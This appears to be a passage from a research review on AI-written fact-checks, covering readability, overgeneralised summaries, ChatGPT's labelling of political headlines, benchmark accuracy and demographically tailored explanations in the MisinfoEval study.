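| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2 | 21.0 |

All three models wrote less readable replies to the convinced believer, the person who most needed the correction. The drop of six to eight points is modest, since one extra syllable in every 14 words lowers the score by six. The low starting level is the bigger problem, because even the replies to the curious skeptic were hard for many adults to read.

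The user's apparent belief may not have caused the drop, either. Only the believer asked for a compilation of evidence, and a model is likely to answer such a request with names of studies and technical terms. To separate the effect of the belief from that of the request, researchers would need a believer who asks a simple question and a skeptic who asks for evidence. Reis and colleagues did not measure anyone's belief, so it is also unknown whether the harder replies would persuade believers less. The models are now more than a year old, and an instruction to write plainly might have removed much of the difficulty.

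### What models leave out when they simplify

Plain language has its own risk, because simplifying a text often removes its qualifications first. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific and technical backgrounds found a model's simplified summary easier to understand than the original in 73 of 92 judgements. The simplifications could still distort the science, so experts corrected them.

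*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reports the largest count of such distortions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles, looking for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping a limit on who or what the result covered, changing the past tense to the present ("reduced" to "reduces"), and turning a finding into a recommendation.

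Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When models summarised those abstracts from a simple instruction, the number rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those medical experts wrote for other doctors.

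Some of these changes are harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee counted any shift from past to present tense, and did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording. Other changes could mislead a patient. One abstract concluded that two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's version omitted the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety by describing the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option".

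An instruction not to introduce inaccuracies raised the number of broad conclusions to 87 of 100 for DeepSeek and 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but lowered it from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A more specific instruction worked much better in a later test on a different task. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 about 59 recommendations from European guidelines on bowel disease. Its answers matched the content of 54 recommendations but expressed the right degree of certainty for only 44, including 5 of the 15 weak recommendations, which call for cautious wording. When the researchers told the model to consider the strength of each recommendation and the quality of its evidence, and to word its answer accordingly, it expressed the right degree of certainty for 56.

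Repeated rewriting can make claims sound even more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tracks words such as "may" as a model paraphrases its own paraphrases. In scientific texts, most of the change in certainty came with the first rewrite. In medical texts it kept accumulating, and by the fifth paraphrase the models' tendency to overstate certainty had grown by a further 13 to 20 percentage points. A tailored verdict could easily go through several such steps, from article to summary to verdict to a version for readers with less education.

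Readers take a flat statement of a research conclusion to apply more widely than a hedged or past-tense one. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people research conclusions as flat statements ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". On a five-point scale, participants judged the past-tense versions 0.36 points less widely applicable than the flat ones, and the hedged versions 0.30 points less. Laypeople also interpreted the conclusions more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A scientist may therefore approve a short verdict that the public will read more broadly than the scientist does.

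Participants found hedged statements slightly less credible. They found past-tense statements slightly more credible than flat ones, so a verdict can state what a study found, and in whom, without repeating "might". Only 6% of people chose the flat statement as the best wording for a finding, compared with 52% of ChatGPT-5's responses. These ratings measure how broadly a conclusion seems to apply, which is close to belief, but they don't directly test whether a simplified verdict leaves people with a false belief.

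### A partly true claim in one sentence

Full Fact's verdict on the smear-test brush, that overexposure to ethylene oxide can be dangerous but devices sterilised with it are not unsafe, shows how a false belief could arise. A model that had to put this in one plain sentence might write:

"The gas used to sterilise the brushes is safe."

This short version answers the worry about the test, but it drops the qualification about overexposure and calls the gas "safe" instead of the finished brush. A reader could wrongly conclude that ethylene oxide is harmless in any amount, which matters to anyone who handles it at work. An experiment that measured only beliefs about the safety of smear tests would not detect this error, and the short version could even score as the better correction.

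The qualification fits in a sentence that is almost as easy to read:

"Too much of this gas can be dangerous, but makers remove it before they sell the brush."

The first sentence scores about 85 on the Flesch formula and the second about 80. Both are far easier to read than any average in the vaccine-myth study. The second also explains why the brush is safe, which someone who believes the myth needs more than the assurance that it is. An editor should therefore check that a simplified verdict keeps the original's limits on dose, group, time and certainty, because a readability score can't detect whether they are missing.

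### Labels between true and false

A veracity label shortens a verdict even further. Labelling the smear-test post "false" would suggest that manufacturers don't use the gas or that it isn't dangerous, and a reader who later learned otherwise might stop trusting the fact-checker. "Half true" avoids that error, but readers still wouldn't know which part of the post is true.

Graded labels may also correct beliefs less. *Fact-Checking*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies of political claims with 20,963 participants, found that fact-checks moved beliefs towards the truth by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was weaker for fact-checks that used a "truth scale", a graphic that places the claim between true and false, and for those that refuted only part of the claim. These comparisons are between studies that may have differed in other ways, such as the claims they tested.

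In a single experiment, Amazeen, Thorson and colleagues (2018), in *Correcting Political and Consumer Misperceptions*, compared corrections that used a truth scale with corrections that relied on explanation. The results were more favourable to the scale, which made fact-checks more effective in some conditions and did not increase partisan backlash. Neither result settles whether "half true" works better than "false" on the same partly true claim, since both concern the use of a scale, not the choice of rating.

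A smaller drop in belief may even be the right outcome for such a claim, because part of it is true. For the smear-test post, a good verdict would reduce readers' belief that the test is dangerous without changing their belief that the gas can be. A single rating of the whole post would combine the two beliefs, so researchers should ask about each separately.

When a model chooses the label, it can also choose one that is stronger than its own explanation supports. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* gives an example from GPT-5, on whether surgery to fix the shoulder blade improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 noted in its explanation that no randomised trials exist, but answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". It also sometimes confused "no evidence" with "no", which in a fact-check would mean confusing "unverifiable"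 with "false".

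## ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines

A wrong label can mislead people who would have judged the claim correctly without help. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT recognised 90% of a set of false political headlines in January 2023, but its fact-checks did not make readers any better at telling true headlines from false ones. Their data suggest that this was largely because of how the model handled true headlines.

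### The experiment

The team recruited 2,159 Americans whose gender, age, race, education and party roughly matched the country's. Each person saw the same 40 real headlines about American politics, laid out like Facebook posts. Half of the headlines were true. Half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. One group, the belief group, answered yes or no to whether each headline was accurate. The team asked a separate sharing group whether they would share each one, because asking people about accuracy can change what they are willing to share.

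The researchers asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, whether each headline was "likely to be true", and kept its first answer. The verdicts were generic, and participants knew that ChatGPT had written them. One condition showed the answer under every headline, and another showed it only if participants clicked a button.

The human fact-checks began with a sentence such as "The above claim is True", commented on the publisher's reputation and gave a few supporting details. The team added the human fact-check condition in 2024 at reviewers' request, so it was not in the preregistration, the analysis plan they had published before collecting data.

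This table gives the size of each arm and its change in discernment, in percentage points, compared with no fact-check.

| Condition | Belief group | Change | Sharing group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fact-check | 241 | – | 267 | – |
| ChatGPT's check shown | 247 | −4.5 | 269 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT's check optional | 261 | −0.3 | 263 | −0.7 |
| Human fact-check shown | 300 | +18.1 | 311 | +9.0 |

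None of the changes from ChatGPT's fact-checks was statistically significant, but both gains from human fact-checks were. When everyone saw ChatGPT's checks, the 95% interval for the effect on belief ran from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 0.9, so a useful benefit is unlikely.

These results describe fairly attentive readers, because the team excluded everyone who failed an attention check. More than half of the people failed in every condition with a recorded failure rate.

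### Why finding false headlines was not enough

Three of the researchers read ChatGPT's answers and sorted them by label.

| ChatGPT's label | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT's 90% accuracy on false headlines means little without its 15% accuracy on true ones, because a program that labelled every headline "false" would catch all the false ones. ChatGPT's response to a true headline was often that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the true headlines were more recent, so the training data may not have covered the events. Prompts that required a "true" or "false" answer did not improve overall accuracy.

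Discernment is belief in true claims minus belief in false ones, so a checker that calls true claims false can cancel the gain from labeling false claims correctly. Suppose belief averages 60% across ten true claims and 40% across ten false ones, which makes discernment 20 points. The checker correctly labels nine of the false claims, and belief in each of those falls by 10 points, bringing the average for false claims down to 31%. But it also calls six of the true claims false, and belief in each of those falls by 15 points, bringing the average for true claims down to 51%. Discernment is still 20 points. If the checker had made only two such mistakes, belief in true claims would average 57% and discernment would rise to 26 points.

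In the experiment, belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 percentage points. Belief in the two false headlines on which it was unsure rose by 9.12 points. Averaged over the 20 true and 20 false headlines, these changes lower discernment by about 2.6 and 0.9 points, together roughly three-quarters of its total drop of 4.5 points. Both findings come from an exploratory analysis, and two headlines are weak evidence for the effect of "unsure" verdicts. Readers may have taken ChatGPT's phrase "it is possible that" as mild support for a headline.

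Belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT labelled correctly did not fall significantly. Even the human fact-checks, which were right about all 20 false headlines, lowered belief in them by only about 2 points. Nearly all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from true headlines, where belief rose by 15.6 points. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the true headlines, so it missed most of that gain.

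Results were also mixed in the sharing group. Willingness to share rose by 11 points for true headlines that ChatGPT labeled true, and by 10 points for false headlines on which its verdict was uncertain.

The gap between human and ChatGPT checks does not show that readers trust people more. The human checks were more accurate, had clearer verdicts and included assurances that the publisher was reliable, and participants were not told who had written them. To isolate trust, an experimenter would have to present the same accurate text both as a person's work and as ChatGPT's.

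### Readers who chose to see the checks

In the optional condition, people in the belief group opened an average of 21.6 of the 40 checks, but few people were close to that average. Across the belief and sharing groups, about half the participants opened nearly all the checks, and the rest opened seven or eight.

People who opened the check on a false headline were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left the check closed, even when ChatGPT had correctly called it false. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people who opened the check were 17 points less likely to believe the headline. In the sharing group, people who opened a check were 29 to 39 points more willing to share the headline, however ChatGPT had labeled it.

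People chose which checks to open, so these differences don't show the effect of reading them. Someone inclined to believe a headline may open the check hoping to confirm it. In the randomised comparison, which is more informative, offering the button barely changed discernment. A publisher that offers verdicts on request therefore can't judge their effect by comparing users with non-users.

### How accurately current models label claims

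The 2023 accuracy figures come from a version of ChatGPT that DeVerna called "now outdated" in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. Web search has made the biggest difference since then.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. GPT-4o matched the exact rating for 27% of claims without search, 77% with search, and 92% when the researchers also supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Much of this improvement came from finding answers PolitiFact had already published, which isn't possible for new claims. The summaries included PolitiFact's rating, and with search alone GPT-4o linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its responses. The effect of search also varied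 by product. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely cited a source, and its accuracy slipped from 32% to 29% with search.

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on claims from 2025 in five languages. The claims and their true or false labels came from Community Notes, the volunteer corrections on X. The scores below are macro-F1 scores out of 100. Macro-F1 averages performance on the two labels, so a model can't do well by always answering "false".

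| Model | Claim only | With extra reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Some of the remaining errors come from the test's labels. When the team independently checked a sample of claims, they agreed with the labels 90.3% of the time, so even a perfect fact-checker would be marked wrong on some claims. Professionals also disagree with one another. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) describes a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed among themselves 59.3% of the time.

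Models can still miss many true claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini recognised 92% of PolitiFact's false and mostly false claims but only 52% of its true and mostly true ones. The full-size model recognised 91% and 66%. These results depend on the cut-off the researchers applied to the models' scores for how misleading each claim was. A different cut-off could have recognised more true claims but fewer false ones.

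This weakness matters more outside the fact-checkers' archives. Wack and Warren collected posts that people on X had asked Grok to check in early 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that received a true or false verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true. In a large collection of verdicts from professional fact-checkers, only 8% were "true". A model tested mainly on such archives could score well and still fail on half of what people ask about. Grok's "true" verdicts held up fairly well in a sample, where Perplexity, a rival system that searches the web, agreed with 84% of them and with 80% of the "false" verdicts.

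Newer chatbots also handle recent news much better than GPT-3.5 did. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the four best chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of factual questions about emerging news.

Audits by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found worse results. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase to chatbots declining fewer questions and searching the web, which exposes them to bad sources. The rate was still above 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit tested 11 products on only ten claims, all false and spreading at the time, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the best models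 are on ordinary questions.

### What the old model explains and what readers explain

ChatGPT's verdicts failed to improve discernment mostly because the model was old. It confirmed 3 of 20 true headlines, and a current model with search would confirm far more. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by newer models improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

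Readers tend to follow wrong labels, and a better model doesn't change that. A 2026 trial of politically slanted chatbots again found that people followed wrong labels. Better models make fewer of these errors, but *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* points out that a system that fails 5% of the time encourages people to rely on it more than one that fails 30% of the time. Readers may then check less often, and each remaining error could do more damage.

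A wrong verdict can also come with persuasive detail. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a false story that a butcher in China's Jilin province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model confirmed the story and cited a police report, although the police had found no such case occurred. Invented facts were the most common fault among the 4,891 flawed explanations the team examined, accounting for about a third. Tailoring such a verdict to its reader would leave the error in place and, if the tailoring worked, make it more convincing.

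In *LiveFact* (2026), a test of recent models, 10.6% of fake claims received the answer "ambiguous" even though the evidence supplied contradicted them. If an "unsure" verdict really does increase belief, such cautious answers could still do harm.

### Prior belief and the checker's reputation

Some readers accept an automated verdict more readily than others. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 302 and 1,072 American adults. Participants read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest violent crime rate in 50 years. They then read a correction, attributed to an AI fact-checker, saying that gun ownership had not changed.

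In the smaller study, people expected such a checker to be right about 70% of the time, though individual guesses ranged from 0% to 100%. After the correction, those with more liberal, pro-gun-control views still believed the claim more than others did.

In the larger study, the researchers told some participants that the checker was 67% accurate and others that it was 97% accurate. The higher figure lowered belief in the claim after the correction by about half a point on a seven-point scale. It also weakened the influence of prior views. For each point towards the liberal, pro-gun-control end of a seven-point scale, belief was 0.43 points higher with the 67% checker and 0.28 points higher with the 97% checker. Prior views also mattered less among people who trusted AI, but the researchers measured that trust rather than assigning it, so other differences between people could explain the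 pattern.

Some of this resistance is reasonable. For example, one reader might think a claim is 70% likely to be true and another might think it is 30% likely. If a checker is right 67% of the time about both true and false claims, its verdict of "false" should lower their estimates to 53% and 17%. The same verdict from a checker that is right 97% of the time should lower them to 7% and 1%. The gap between the two readers shrinks from 36 points to about 5, but in the study the influence of prior views fell by only a third. Participants may have doubted the 97% figure, since they rated that checker's reliability at 4.99 out of 7, compared with 4.53 for the 67% checker.

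Neither study had an uncorrected group, so they can't show how much the correction reduced belief. In earlier experiments without a correction, run by the same laboratory, attitudes to gun control correlated with belief in the claim at 0.44. In the larger study, the correlation was 0.34 with the 67% checker and 0.23 with the 97% one, which suggests that even a mediocre checker weakens the influence of prior views. But this compares different samples, and both studies used a single false claim that favoured one side.

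Publishing a checker's accuracy might therefore make people more willing to accept its corrections, but a single percentage can mislead them. Someone who sees the label "false" needs to know how often that label is right. ChatGPT labeled 22 of the 40 headlines false, and 18 of those labels (82%) were right. In a feed with four true headlines for every false one, the same error rates would make the label right only 53% of the time.

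## Explanations written for a reader's age, education and politics

ChatGPT's verdicts did not help readers judge political headlines, largely because of its wrong labels. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model the correct label and asking it only to explain. In *MisinfoEval*, Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4, then had it tailor explanations to a reader's age, sex, race, education and politics. They report in the abstract that people shown personalised explanations were significantly more accurate at identifying misinformation. However, the accuracy figures behind that claim compare different kinds of reader rather than tailored and generic explanations.

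### The simulated news feed

The team built a web page resembling Facebook or X and showed each participant five headlines, each with its picture and source. The headlines came from a pool of 188 true and 185 false ones. Participants had to like, share or flag at least three of the five posts. A "Find out more" button opened a pop-up with a veracity label and, in most versions, an explanation. In the pop-up, participants also answered whether they believed the headline and how helpful they found the information.

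The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Of 9,262 recruits, 4,950 passed checks such as writing down how many posts the feed contained. Among those who gave their details, 74% were white, 64% were men and only 1% were over 65.

In Phase I, people judged the headlines without help, then judged them again with one of five generic interventions:

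- The label alone.
- The label, with a sentence crediting it to an AI model trained on web data.
- The label, with a sentence crediting it to non-partisan fact-checkers.
- The label, with a "reaction frame", in which GPT-2, a much older model, guessed what the headline's writer wanted readers to think and do.
- The label, with GPT-4's explanation, in under 100 words, of why the headline was true or false.

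Phase II added tailored explanations. The prompt was the same as for the generic GPT-4 explanation, except that it specified a text "that will appeal to" a particular reader, such as an uneducated white man aged 18 to 29 with conservative beliefs. It also included an instruction not to mention the type of reader.

### Two explanations of one false headline

According to one false headline, special forces had arrested "Deep State Dr. Anthony Fauci", who led the American government's infectious disease institute. GPT-4's generic explanation is that the arrest did not happen, because "any significant legal action against him would be prominent in the national media" and no such coverage or official announcement exists. The explanation also includes advice to check facts with reputable sources.

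The version for a young, conservative, uneducated white man says that the headline is false "because there's no evidence". It points out that people often use terms like "Deep State" without proof, and that Fauci isn't part of a conspiracy just because someone disagrees with his advice. It ends with "Don't believe everything you read on the internet, mate. Always consider the source."

The tailored text acknowledges that a reader may dislike Fauci's advice, which could make the verdict easier to accept. But it leaves out the one checkable reason for thinking the arrest never happened. A reader who distrusts national newspapers might not have found that reason convincing, but the tailored text gives no other evidence. The word "mate" is also an odd choice for an American.

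If this version persuaded more people, the cause could be its informal tone, its shorter sentences or its concession about Fauci. None of these depends on the reader being white, male or young, so the text might persuade readers it wasn't written for just as well.

### What the generic explanations achieved

All five generic interventions raised accuracy, which here means the percentage of headlines that participants correctly judged true or false.

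| Intervention | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False headlines shared before | False headlines shared after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 55.00% | 79.25% | 5.12% | 4.18% |
| Credited to AI | 51.87% | 90.98% | 9.59% | 16.95% |
| Credited to fact-checkers | 55.77% | 89.97% | 2.36% | 5.60% |
| Reaction frame | 55.07% | 95.84% | 4.62% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4 explanation | 52.16% | 93.88% | 3.66% | 7.26% |

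GPT-4's generic explanation, which was not tailored to the reader, produced the largest rise, 41.72 percentage points. Gabriel and colleagues quote this figure in their abstract.

These rises are too large to interpret as ordinary changes of belief. With equal numbers of true and false headlines and no "not sure" answers, a rise in accuracy from 52.16% to 93.88% corresponds to a rise in discernment from about 4 points to about 88. That 83-point gain is more than four times the 18-point gain from human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. The pop-up showed participants the correct answer before they gave their own, so many may simply have repeated the label.

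The ranking of the interventions also suggests that the quality of the reasons made little difference. A sentence crediting the label to AI contains no evidence about the headline, yet it brought accuracy to within three points of GPT-4's explanation. The reaction frame, which contains only guesses about motives, scored highest. Participants apparently didn't need to know the basis for the label, though they may have needed some reassurance that it had one.

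The team collected a second judgement only when someone opened the pop-up, so the later figures describe people who chose to look. The study also had no group that judged the headlines twice without help, which would have shown how much accuracy changes on a second attempt, though that change is unlikely to be anywhere near 40 points.

### The unexpected rise in sharing

Participants shared more false headlines after three of the five interventions, including GPT-4's explanation. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to check the claims with others they trusted. Flagging of false headlines also rose after GPT-4's explanation, from 3.10% to 38.17%, so most participants who reacted to the correction reacted as intended.

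The rise in sharing may not be reliable. The GPT-4 figures come from 742 judgements before the explanation and 604 after it. If about half of these judgements concerned false headlines, the number of shares rose from roughly 14 to 22. Participants also had to like, share or flag at least three posts, so some may have clicked a button only to complete the task.

An earlier draft, *Generative AI in the Era of "Alternative Facts"* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), gives more reason for doubt. It reported results from 195 workers in January of that year. Sharing of false headlines fell from 4.90% to 0.54% after GPT-4's explanation, and rose from 6.41% to 16.22% after the bare label. The direction of the change reversed for three of the five interventions between the draft and the published paper. Neither version is enough for a platform to conclude that explanations make people spread falsehoods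 or stop them from doing so.

### How well the tailored texts fitted their readers

In the first part of Phase II, the team inferred each reader's profile from answers to survey questions on social and political issues. They compared the answers with those typical of a few preset groups, such as moderate, white, educated women aged 30 to 49, and chose the most likely group. GPT-4 had already written explanations for these groups. None of the groups was liberal. The team inferred the profiles because real platforms often don't know their users' race or sex, or can't use that information for privacy reasons.

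Participants also reported their actual characteristics, which allowed the team to calculate an alignment score:

Alignment = (number of attributes that match the reader) ÷ (number of attributes in the prompt)

The team called a text "aligned" if it matched at least two of the reader's five attributes, a score of 0.4, and "misaligned" if it matched fewer. The highest score was 0.6, so even the best-fitting texts matched only three attributes.

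A text can easily score 0.4 by accident. Suppose a 28-year-old liberal white woman with a degree receives a text written for a moderate, uneducated white woman aged 50 to 64. The text counts as aligned because it matches her race and sex, although it doesn't match her politics, education or age.

The conservative profile had only three attributes (conservative, uneducated and male). In the draft, Gabriel and colleagues explain that its scores could therefore only be multiples of one-third. One match gives 0.33, which is below the cut-off, and two give 0.67, which is above the highest score anyone received. If the published study used the same rule, nobody who read the conservative text counted as aligned. The helpfulness results could then not be used to judge whether a text written for conservatives appeals to conservatives.

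### Helpfulness ratings

Participants rated the explanations on a four-point scale. Aligned texts averaged 2.90, generic ones 2.71 and misaligned ones 2.61. The texts with the highest alignment score, 0.6, averaged 2.98. The difference between aligned and generic texts was statistically significant but small, at 0.19 points.

For a publisher, the average over all tailored texts matters more, because a system that guesses readers' profiles will often guess badly. In this study, 49.5% of the tailored texts were aligned. Weighting the aligned and non-aligned averages by their shares gives about 2.75 for all tailored texts, 0.04 above the generic ones. Lower ratings from the other readers almost cancelled the benefit to those whose profile the system guessed partly right.

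The order of the texts complicates even this comparison. According to the draft, everyone read the generic explanations first and the tailored ones second, for the same five headlines. By the second round, participants already knew which headlines were false and why, so they may have found another explanation less useful because it was redundant, or more useful because it added something new. Showing half the participants the tailored version first would have separated the effect of the text from that of the order.

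Different people also read the aligned and misaligned texts. If white women rate any explanation generously, for example, texts written for white women will seem well tailored. Each person's rating of the generic text could help correct for this, since a generous rater should have rated that text highly too.

### The accuracy result

Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of helpfulness may be unreliable, so they also measured accuracy. They recruited 157 people to judge 150 claims. Average accuracy was 85.89% in one group and 76.65% in the other. If the groups did not really differ, the probability of a gap this large would be 0.008.

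The researchers describe the lower-scoring group in two ways. In the results, they report 76.65% accuracy for "non-personalized" users, which suggests that this group read generic explanations. In the introduction, they say they compared personalised explanations with misaligned ones.

The appendix supports the second description. All 157 participants read texts that GPT-4 had tailored to a conservative white man aged 18 to 24. Only the man's education varied: 105 people saw texts for an educated man and 52 saw texts for an uneducated one. The team chose this target because earlier research had found that right-leaning users are disproportionately targeted by misinformation and involved in spreading it. Only 54 participants described themselves as right-leaning, while 23 were left-leaning and the politics of the rest were unknown.

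"Aligned" in this part of the study therefore describes the reader. Any white man reached the cut-off of 0.4 through race and sex alone, even if he was a 60-year-old liberal. A Black woman reached it only if she matched on at least two of age, education and politics. The comparison shows that, after reading texts written for the target reader, people who resembled that reader were more accurate than people who didn't.

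Readers with high alignment scores in *MisinfoEval* might have been more accurate with any explanation, or with none. In *Persuasion at Play* (2025), another study of how people judge claims after reading model-written arguments, young, male and urban participants were correct more often than old, female and rural ones. Being young and being male are also two of the five attributes that raised a reader's alignment score in *MisinfoEval*. To rule out this possibility, the *MisinfoEval* researchers would have needed to assign explanations at random, so that some young white men read ones written for older women.

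The study also didn't test accuracy after a generic explanation in Phase II. The closest comparison is with Phase I, where participants scored 93.88% after reading a generic GPT-4 explanation, eight points above the aligned readers in Phase II. Participants who saw only the label scored 79.25%, slightly above the misaligned readers. Because these figures come from different samples, they can't show that the generic explanation is better. But they don't support the view that tailoring improves accuracy, and the high score for the generic explanation leaves little room for improvement.

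Accuracy with generic explanations was already near 94%, so tailoring could add at most six points. Detecting a rise from 94% to 96% would take about 1,900 independent judgements per arm by the 16/d² rule. Researchers could make the test more sensitive by asking about the headlines a week later, without the label on the screen. Participants who had merely copied the label would have forgotten the answer by then, but a good explanation might help people remember it.

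*MisinfoEval* therefore supports only the conclusion that people somewhat preferred explanations written for a reader who shared a few of their characteristics. Whether those explanations corrected more false beliefs than generic ones remains untested.

### Other tests with human readers

Researchers have also tested demographically tailored political messages on people and found no clear benefit. Noels and colleagues describe a preregistered experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored messages to up to nine personal attributes. On average, the tailored messages were no more effective than a well-written generic one. In two studies by Argyle and colleagues (2025) on controversial American political issues, customised messages were also not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

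The lack of an advantage in political persuasion is a reason to expect little from tailoring corrections to readers' demographics. A policy argument can appeal to many values, so there should be more ways to tailor it than an answer about whether an arrest took place. Tailoring could still work better for verdicts, because correcting a factual belief differs from persuading someone about a policy.

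The human evidence on corrections themselves has the same gap as *MisinfoEval*. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, the personalised bot helped people at most levels of education, and the change in belief did not differ significantly between men and women. But the control group had no bot, so the study cannot separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of using a bot.

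Other teams have replaced human readers with models. ROC HCI, a research group at the University of Rochester, reports that GPT-4o-mini rated corrections tailored to demographics and personality 3.99 out of 5 for persuasiveness. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (Wen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tailored explanations to age, sex, education, news habits and thinking style, also for simulated readers, and left collecting human preferences to future work.

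### Correct labels with wrong reasons

*MisinfoEval* gave GPT-4 the correct label for every headline, but GPT-4 had to find the reasons without searching the web. A master's student from outside the team read the explanations for all 373 headlines and judged that 90 of them (24.13%) used faulty reasoning to support the correct label. About 79% relied on the model's memory of news events.

The accuracy measure could not detect these faults, because a participant who correctly called a headline false scored a point even if the explanation gave a bad reason. If an explanation had said the Fauci headline was false because special forces have never arrested anyone, a reader who believed it would have judged the headline correctly but also gained a new false belief.

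Readers don't reliably reject bad reasons. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The deceptive explanations were misleading by design, whereas GPT-4's faults in *MisinfoEval* were mistakes, but a confident mistake can look much the same to a reader.

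The 24.13% figure comes from one person's judgement of a model released in 2023, and Gabriel and colleagues do not report separate error rates for generic and tailored texts. Current models do better when they receive the evidence and an existing explanation to rewrite. Wen and colleagues asked eight models to tailor explanations this way, and three models judged whether each rewrite preserved the verdict and stayed within the evidence. By majority vote, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's rewrites passed, compared with 83.2% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 74.0% of those by Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model. A publisher that tailors verdicts can avoid most of these errors by choosing a reliable model and giving it a checked source text. However, even a 1% failure rate produces many faulty versions when every verdict has thousands of readers.

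### How the reader's stated identity changed the writing

Gabriel and colleagues also measured how GPT-4's style changed with the reader profile. They started with explanations for a conservative, white, uneducated man aged 30 to 49, then changed one attribute at a time. Higher scores mean the text is easier to read or more formal, depending on the measure.

| Reader named in the prompt | Average words | Readability | Formality |
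|---|---|---|---|
| None (generic) | 52.6 | 40.7 | 92.6 |
| Starting profile | 58.4 | 56.0 | 78.0 |
| Liberal instead of conservative | 58.5 | 56.0 | 77.8 |
| Black instead of white | 58.3 | 59.3 | 71.4 |
| Educated instead of uneducated | 63.2 | 38.4 | 96.5 |
| Female instead of male | 58.6 | 51.6 | 87.8 |
| Aged 65 or over | 56.0 | 55.0 | 81.7 |

Education had the largest effect. The word "educated" in the prompt lowered readability by about 18 points and raised formality by about the same amount. Some change is reasonable, since people with less schooling may find long words harder. But the prompt had only two levels of education, and in the helpfulness study the team inferred a reader's education level from opinions on social and political issues, which are a crude guide to how well an adult reads.

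The effect of race is harder to defend. When GPT-4 wrote for a Black man instead of a white man with the same education, age and politics, its text was easier to read and 6.6 points less formal. Since only race differed, the change reflects an assumption about how Black people talk or read. The text was also nearly 10 points more formal for women than for men. Gabriel and colleagues do not consider the informal language inherently harmful in this setting, but they see it as a sign of potentially discriminatory assumptions.

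The harm would depend on whether the content changed along with the tone. A less formal version with the same evidence may merely seem patronising, but a simpler version that also drops evidence or qualifications gives some groups a weaker case for the verdict. This could happen as it did in the Fauci example, where the generic text explained why an arrest would have been widely reported and the version for an uneducated man did not. These averages measure only style, so they can't show how often GPT-4 left out such reasons.

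Changing the reader's politics had almost no effect on any of the three measures. The political tailoring may have changed the arguments instead, as in the remark about disagreeing with Fauci. But if tailored texts differ from generic ones mainly in their plainer words and friendlier tone, a publisher could offer those to everyone without guessing anyone's race.

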